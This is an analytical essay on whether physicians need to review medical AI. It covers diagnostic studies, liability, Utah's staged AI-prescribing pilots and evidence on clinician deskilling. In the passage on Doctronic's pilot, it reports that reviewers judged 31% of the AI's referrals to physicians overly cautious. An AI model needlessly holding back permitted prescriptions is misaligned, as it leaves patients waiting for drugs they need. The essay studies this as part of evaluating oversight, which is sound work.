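Medical Economics summarizes the evidence for the claim about the five tasks. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters judged that Google's AMIE drew out the patient's complaint well in 97% of cases and that physicians did so in 50%. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. An early version of Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed about four times as many of 56 hard cases as physicians did, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In the later comparison, which allowed reference works, the ratio was 2.3.

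In one of the cited studies, a randomized trial from 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care. A program can adjust a dose between appointments, which few clinics have the staff to do, so the faster result probably reflects more frequent attention as much as better judgement.

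Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, for instance at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disturbance. Topol objected that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not test real-world medicine. Emanuel told Southwick that such studies are rare because nobody has settled how to approve autonomous AI, who is liable for its mistakes or who pays for it. He has a point, because a rule that requires a supervising physician also prevents most of the trials that could show whether the physician is needed.

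The physician Sumant Ranji objects on different grounds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that decades of research on the quality of care have shown that improving a process, such as ordering the recommended test, often fails to improve an outcome, such as whether the patient recovers. The studies behind the *JAMA* essay mostly measure processes. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which clinicians' notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

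This is a good reason not to conclude that AI alone gives better care. Evidence that a physician's review improves patients' outcomes is just as scarce, so there is equally good reason not to assume that it does. The Kenyan trial also tested clinicians working with AI, so we can learn little from it about how AI would do without them.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that nobody with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That may be true, but it concerns what patients want, and someone with no doctor within reach might feel differently. He also doubts that performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine. The AMA's new framework, published with the Digital Medicine Society, supports this point better by holding physicians responsible for balancing competing risks and for making decisions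 that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. A correct diagnosis does not settle which harm a patient would rather risk, as the case of the watch repairer and his tremor illustrated. But this only shows that someone has to talk to the patient, and a doctor could do that while letting a system read the scan.

### When corrections add errors

The third step of the argument relies on the pooled experiments in which people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Emanuel and his co-authors explain the result partly by algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. About 75% of studies have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce a mistake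 than to find one.

Suppose a system writes 10,000 prescriptions and gets 10 wrong, which matches Emanuel's figure of 99.9% accuracy. (The other numbers here are invented.) A physician reviews them all, catches 6 of the 10 mistakes, and wrongly rejects one in 200 of the correct prescriptions, or about 50. Errors rise from 10 before the review to about 54 after it, so Emanuel is right about the number of errors.

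But the 50 new errors may be much less serious than the 6 that the physician prevented. If a rejected prescription only makes the patient wait a day for a second look, the review is worthwhile as long as a wrong prescription is more than about eight times as bad as the wait. A wrong prescription would be that bad for a drug that interacts dangerously with another, but probably not for an acne cream. The review is harder to justify if a rejection leaves a patient without a heart drug for a week. Letting the physician only hold a case for a second opinion therefore does less harm than letting them substitute another treatment. Average accuracy, which most of the pooled experiments measured, doesn't show this difference.

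*Medical Economics* compares medicine with chess, where computers overtook people and, by 2017, even the best teams of people and computers. It leaves out that a chess program receives the whole position as input, whereas a clinician may know something a medical model doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped eating or cannot afford the drug. Written test cases seldom give the clinician any information the model lacks. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, calls for studies in live clinics.

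The argument is therefore convincing for tasks in which the system has all the relevant information, has proved more accurate than the clinicians who would review it, and makes no rare but disastrous errors that those clinicians would catch. Reading a retina for diabetic damage comes close to meeting these conditions, but deciding whether to send home someone with chest pain does not, at least on present evidence.

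### The clinician as guarantor

Toro-Tobon and colleagues also criticize clinician review, but for a different reason. They argue that it shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably catch its errors. Their example is an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer.

The doctor has the final say, but the law treats her two possible mistakes unequally. If she follows the tool's flag and the biopsy finds a cyst, the patient has had a needless procedure, but few people would blame the doctor. If she overrules the flag and the lump is cancer, she may be liable for the delay, and the flag will be in the record. A cautious doctor might order the biopsy even though she is fairly sure the tool is wrong. The developer can point out that a doctor made the decision.

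In the CORA experiment on skin disease, physicians reached the right answer in about a third of the decisions where the model was wrong. A physician's check is worth having, but developers should not rely on it as the main protection for patients. It may still be the only protection, because regulation is uneven. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that American and European regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, while hospitals often develop emergency risk scores themselves without outside review, and primary care doctors use general-purpose language models that no regulator has assessed for medicine.

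Abulibdeh and several co-authors also argue, in the 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce review to cursory approval, which reassures people without protecting them. According to a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues, summarized in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The endocrinologist has the authority and the ability, but she may have very little time. Unless the developer has published how often the tool mistakes cysts for cancer, she also lacks the most useful piece of knowledge.

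This criticism and the *JAMA* essay describe opposite failures, though they seem to support each other. Emanuel and his co-authors worry that doctors will overrule a good system too often, while Toro-Tobon and colleagues worry that doctors cannot be relied on to overrule a bad one. The experiments on reliance showed that both happen, and they call for different remedies. If doctors overrule too much, a hospital can remove the review once the system is clearly better. Removing it when doctors approve too much changes little for patients, and someone still has to prevent the errors and pay for the ones that get through.

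*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, divides the work of governing medical AI among national bodies such as the FDA, the hospital that adopts a product, and the clinician, who ends up with much of it. Liability could be divided similarly. The developer would answer for mistakes typical of the tool, such as confusing cysts with cancers. The hospital would answer for using the tool on patients unlike those it was tested on. The endocrinologist would answer for what only she could know, such as the patient's recent radiotherapy to the neck. She would then have less reason to order a biopsy she thinks pointless.

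Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether a company whose AI renews a prescription is as responsible as a doctor who signs one, mostly because hardly anyone has asked them to (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026).

### Utah's stages

Utah is trying a third approach, in which a system starts under full review and gets lighter supervision if it performs well. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules for one company to gather evidence. In early 2026, it allowed Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. Federal regulators have signaled they do not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

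The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the program. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Nolla Health, which Utah approved later, was the first company to meet the board before getting permission, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

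Nolla's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, goes beyond renewals because its AI starts new treatments. Patients with mild to moderate acne photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It may not prescribe pills, and it must refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne to a clinician. The most likely side effects of treatment are redness, dryness and peeling.

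| Stage | Who has the final say | When a physician can intervene | Whose license the prescription carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians | Before the pharmacy receives it | A physician's |
| Next 400 patients | The AI | At a weekly review, after the patient may have started treatment | A physician's |
| Later patients | The AI | At a monthly check of at least 10% of cases | A physician's |

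Physicians lose the final say after the first stage and have fewer chances to intervene with each stage, but every prescription is still issued under a physician's license. By the final stage, up to 90% of the prescriptions may go out without that physician looking at them. Patients can reach a licensed physician with questions at any hour, but that physician may know nothing about their case. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint applies even more strongly here than to the endocrinologist, because the endocrinologist had examined the lump.

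The state has taken some precautions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, patients keep the right to sue for malpractice, companies may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use, and each company must either carry insurance that covers errors by the AI or set aside its own funds. An analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), adds that the agreement does not change the professional standard of care. An injured patient therefore probably has someone to sue, but the agreement leaves the courts to decide whether the named physician would share the blame for a prescription that nobody reviewed.

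### What should move a system to the next stage

Nolla may advance only if its prescriptions match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stop", a fact such as pregnancy that rules out the treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

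Small samples make these tests easier to pass than they look. If 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions match, the true rate could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The hard-stop requirement is stricter in principle, but its strength depends on how many patients have a hard stop. If 10 of the 100 do, a system that misses one hard stop in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. With 50 such patients, it would almost never pass. The state should therefore count hard stops as well as patients, and it can add more by entering invented patients who are pregnant or under age. It already has outside firms stress-test the systems, and in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases in advance.

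Agreement also differs from correctness. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the licensing board in June that agreement rates alone cannot establish that Doctronic's tool is safe to work independently. The College wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied patient groups on whether the tool misses significant problems, causes medication errors, or wrongly approves or denies renewals.

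Doctronic's early figures illustrate the difficulty. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal.

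The higher figure corrects for needlessly cautious reviewers, but it also makes mistakes harder to see. Suppose each physician would independently catch 70% of unsafe renewals. One reviewer would then approve 30% of them, but if approval from either of two reviewers is enough, 51% would get through. The physicians also judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If it never asked about a new dizzy spell, both reviewers could approve a blood pressure drug that was causing it. To find such omissions, a clinician would have to interview a sample of patients again without seeing the AI's notes.

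The other 28% of requests went to a physician, and the reviewers called 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more requests. That would help patients who are waiting for a drug they need, but the 91% agreement rate was measured before any such change. Anyone who adjusts the threshold should have to measure agreement again, especially on cases that the old version referred and the new one approves.

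Utah has already corrected one weakness. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, little more than one for each drug on its list, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. The state also removed butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. It scores disagreements by potential harm, and the reported ones ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcomes were to be measured in later phases.

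The state should start measuring outcomes before it loosens the review. Once Nolla has passed the first stage, the state could randomly assign half of the next patients to have a physician approve the prescription in advance and the other half to have it reviewed later. It could then compare how many patients in each group stopped treatment because of irritation, how many got better and how long they waited. Serious harm from acne creams is too rare to show up in a few hundred patients, but the comparison would show how often the advance review changed a prescription and whether the changes were improvements. This would directly test the claim in the *JAMA* essay on a condition for which a mistake does little harm.

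The final stage is the weakest at finding new problems. Suppose the AI writes 300 prescriptions a month and three are wrong. A reviewer who checks a random 10% has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the wrong ones in a month and an 85% chance over six months, and must still recognize the mistake. Six months may be soon enough for a cream that reddens the skin, but not for a drug that can stop the heart. The faster a fault could do lasting damage, the sooner the review should be able to catch it, and many of the drugs on Doctronic's list could do such damage much sooner than acne creams.

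The autonomy a company has earned also has to be revocable. Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, after which a physician again reviews every prescription. A major update to the underlying model should trigger the same review, even if nobody has been harmed, because the earlier agreement rates were measured on a different system.

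## Skill: whether clinicians can keep the judgement they are asked to exercise

The physicians who review AI prescriptions in Utah learned to prescribe without AI. Their successors may not, and the current reviewers may get worse at prescribing if software does it for them for long enough. Most plans for using AI in medicine rely on clinicians to notice its mistakes, so it matters whether clinicians will still be able to.

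### Losing a skill and never having it

Deskilling is a clinician's loss of unaided ability after working with a system that does part of the task. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes it from never-skilling, in which a trainee fails to develop an essential ability, and mis-skilling, in which the AI's errors or bias reinforce bad habits. A doctor who could once find small growths in the bowel but now overlooks them when the software is off has been deskilled. A trainee who has always had the software may never have learned to find them. Another trainee may have learned from faulty software to ignore a dangerous kind of flat growth, and will feel as competent as other clinicians.

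These problems are not strictly tied to a clinician's age. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a 2026 paper, points out that clinicians can learn an AI's mistakes at any stage of their careers. A senior doctor may also be a novice with a condition she has rarely seen.

Deskilling can also mean that a task comes to require less skill, which is the first definition given in *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026). That can be good for patients, and it may only mean that clinicians should learn something else. Ong and colleagues note that calculators in schools raised similar fears in the 1960s. Schools kept teaching the core skills and gave more time to harder reasoning, and the fears proved unfounded. But a calculator is almost never wrong, so a pupil seldom needs to catch its mistakes.

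### Does checking require the skill?

The worry about deskilling amounts to an argument that AI weakens its own safeguard:

1. A clinician's review protects patients only if the clinician could have judged the case without the system.
2. Working with the system erodes that ability.
3. So the review protects patients less and less as use of the system grows.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, assumes that unaided competence is "the very skill on which safe oversight depends". This is too strong for some checks. If software marks a spot on a scan, the doctor only has to judge that spot, which is easier than finding it. But to notice a cancer that the software missed, she has to search the whole image as if she had no software.

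Even doctors who have the skill may not use it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, reports that with AI they looked less often and for less time at the images that contained cancer. They were better at dismissing false alarms, according to an editorial that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in a set of only 60 examinations, so the fall in sensitivity may be smaller in ordinary work.

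Experience helps somewhat. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms and the most experienced for 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would therefore see little difference between its least and most experienced radiologists.

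So the first step holds best for errors that clinicians cannot check against anything on the screen. They need unaided skill to catch those errors, but their review can fail long before they lose that skill.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

*Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper that surveys accounts of skill loss, describes how clinicians who delegate a task lose the chance to repeat it and have their mistakes corrected. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

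Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures under the new arrangement. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

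A comparison of two periods cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes. Poland suspended its bowel screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

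On days when the software was on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the earlier 28.4%, though chance could explain that gap. If it doesn't, either the doctors lost so much skill that the software could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection on days with and without the software.

Detection rates also fell unevenly, from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Budzyń and colleagues note that rates fell most at the clinics where they were highest at the start, which is what happens when unusually high rates return to normal. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy did not change.

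Even if the software did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors to lose a skill they have practiced for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. If so, their attention declined more than their ability, and they might recover quickly.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both this study and the Polish one. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and most adenomas begin as small polyps.

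| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group became significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

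The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on but learned little that lasted. Their detection rate was higher in the last phase than in the first, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did 299 of the group's 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and only 56 of 476 in the last. Once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, the odds ratio is 1.03.

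Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish result to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any bad habit had time to fade. The difference in measures may matter as much. The adenomas missed in Poland were not the advanced ones, and many were probably small, whereas the Norwegian count excludes anything under 5 millimeters. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian study ran from 2021 to 2025, long enough for improvement through ordinary practice to hide a small loss of skill, especially among less experienced doctors.

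A Japanese hospital provides a partial test of the timing explanation, because it installed the software in only half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers its work from 2021 to 2023. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors with high detection rates improved faster. Working both with and without AI over the same period therefore does not always make doctors worse. But this was one hospital, and improvement from three years of practice could again conceal a loss of skill.

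### Radiologists and trainees

The clearest sign that a loss of skill can be temporary comes from a study of chest scans. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, had three senior radiologists reread 980 scans that they had first reported before they ever used AI. The radiologists had originally noted at least one lung nodule (a small spot that is occasionally an early cancer) on 37.8% of the scans. When they stopped using AI after about 26 months of routine use and reread the scans, they noted nodules on 26.5%. After three months without AI, the share was 43.2%.

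Because the scans were the same each time, a change in patients cannot explain the result. But nobody established which nodules were real, so a higher share may reflect more false alarms or better reading. The radiologists also reread the scans without the other information they would have had in ordinary work, which could explain a low figure in the second reading but not the recovery in the third. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimeters or less, a size that the Norwegian colonoscopy study mostly left out.

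Never-skilling is harder to study, because researchers need a comparison group that trained without AI. Ke and colleagues warn of the risk in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article, but Monnerat notes in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. The nearest experiment is from software engineering. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

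Studies that sound more encouraging often measure how well clinicians work with AI rather than what skill they have without it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight Italian radiology trainees scored lung damage from Covid-19 on 150 chest X-rays. They made smaller errors with AI and resisted its larger mistakes. The researchers did not test them without AI afterwards, so the study does not show what they learned from using it.

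Trainees can learn from AI when they use it for practice. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomized study in which 12 trainees learned to read breast ultrasound scans. They scored 38 after learning by themselves, 52 with a computer's help and 54 with an expert. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* compares two studies of medical students. Those who practiced with AI on 100 hip X-rays became better at finding fractures, while those who practiced on 15 chest X-rays did no better than students without AI. Fifteen images may have been too few to learn from, though the tasks also differed.

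### What might preserve the skill

Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The proposed solutions fall into three groups. Researchers have tested parts of each, but have rarely measured their effect on clinicians' unaided skill.

**Committing to a view first.** Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, tells trainees to finish their own reading before they open the AI's. This keeps them practicing, and it fits the experiment on the order of opinions, although that experiment measured only the quality of the answers and did not later test people without AI. It may also take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies of chest scans and found that radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's marks took about 78 seconds longer per scan, while seeing the marks from the start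 saved about 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if the 78 seconds are right, a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day would need another 52 minutes. A busy radiologist may glance at the scan, record a token opinion and open the AI's output.

**Periodic work without AI.** The Polish doctors worked without the software in 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies, and their unaided detection still fell. If the software caused the decline, working without it this often was not enough to prevent the decline. The three radiologists recovered after three months without AI, which suggests that a longer break might work better. Neither study was designed to test a remedy, and Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in an order decided by chance.

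Sánchez proposes regular audits of unaided competence, but nobody has yet tested them. Auditing one doctor's detection rate would be slow, because a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from that doctor before it introduced the software and 800 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. Testing the doctor on recorded examinations with known answers, including growths that the software misses, would give a result in an afternoon. This would show whether she had lost the ability to find growths, but she would probably pay more attention during a test than usual.

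In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, Cottingham (2026) reports that Nan Liu, whose team wrote the *Nature Medicine* article, would have students show that they can reason alone before they use AI as a clinical tool, then practice finding and correcting its errors. Abdulnour and colleagues propose a method for supervisors called DEFT-AI. As Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI* describes it, the supervisor asks for the trainee's own diagnosis and what they typed into the AI, then for evidence on both sides, then where their reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right. The supervisor then teaches the trainee and advises them on using AI safely. Both plans are sensible, but neither is backed by a trial showing that it preserves skill.

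A study cited by Chanda and colleagues found that flawed advice can still mislead clinicians trained in how AI works. Sánchez describes a trial of this kind in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. The need for training is clearer for students, because those misled by false explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

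### Skills that medicine can afford to lose

Doctors once tasted urine for the sweetness that indicates diabetes. Nobody teaches this skill now, and patients are better off. The chemical test that replaced it is more accurate, and a second device can take over if the first one breaks. Laboratories can also tell when the test has failed without using the old skill, by checking it with a sample of known sugar content.

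Medicine has only partly given up the skill of reading cervical smears. Britain's screening program now tests each sample for the human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers, and staff examine the cells under a microscope only when the virus is present. The change cut the number of smears to be read by 80% to 85%, and the work moved from 45 laboratories to 8. Most laboratories could lose the skill because the few that kept it had enough smears to stay in practice. However, there are now fewer places to train new readers.

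Finding small adenomas unaided might go the same way if AI finds enough of them. Suppose a doctor's rate is 28%, software raises it to 36%, and reliance on the software lowers the unaided rate to 22%. The gain of eight points is the average from 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, and the loss is the Polish one. If the software is on for a share *f* of colonoscopies, the clinic's overall rate is

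36*f* + 22(1 − *f*),

which is higher than 28 once *f* is above 43%. A clinic that nearly always has the software on would find more adenomas despite the lost skill.

Budzyń and colleagues doubt the eight-point gain, because doctors in such trials may have become worse at the unaided colonoscopies used for comparison. In Poland the software seemed to add three points (25.3% against 22.4%), but both figures were below the starting rate. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a large American study that largely avoids this problem. It compared 42 veterans' facilities that had the software with 97 control facilities, over more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. The gain therefore seems real, although the experienced Norwegian doctors did not benefit.

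Better average results still do not meet the standard of the urine test, because nothing on the screen shows when the software has missed an adenoma, and the patient may learn of it years later as a cancer. An update could make the software worse at finding one kind of growth, and if all of a clinic's doctors had lost the skill, no one there would notice. Before accepting that loss, a hospital would need another way to find such failures, as the British laboratories had because they kept some readers in practice. A few doctors could work without the software for long stretches and review a random sample of recordings from colleagues who use it. Until a hospital has such a check, it cannot let its doctors' skill lapse and also name them as the safeguard.
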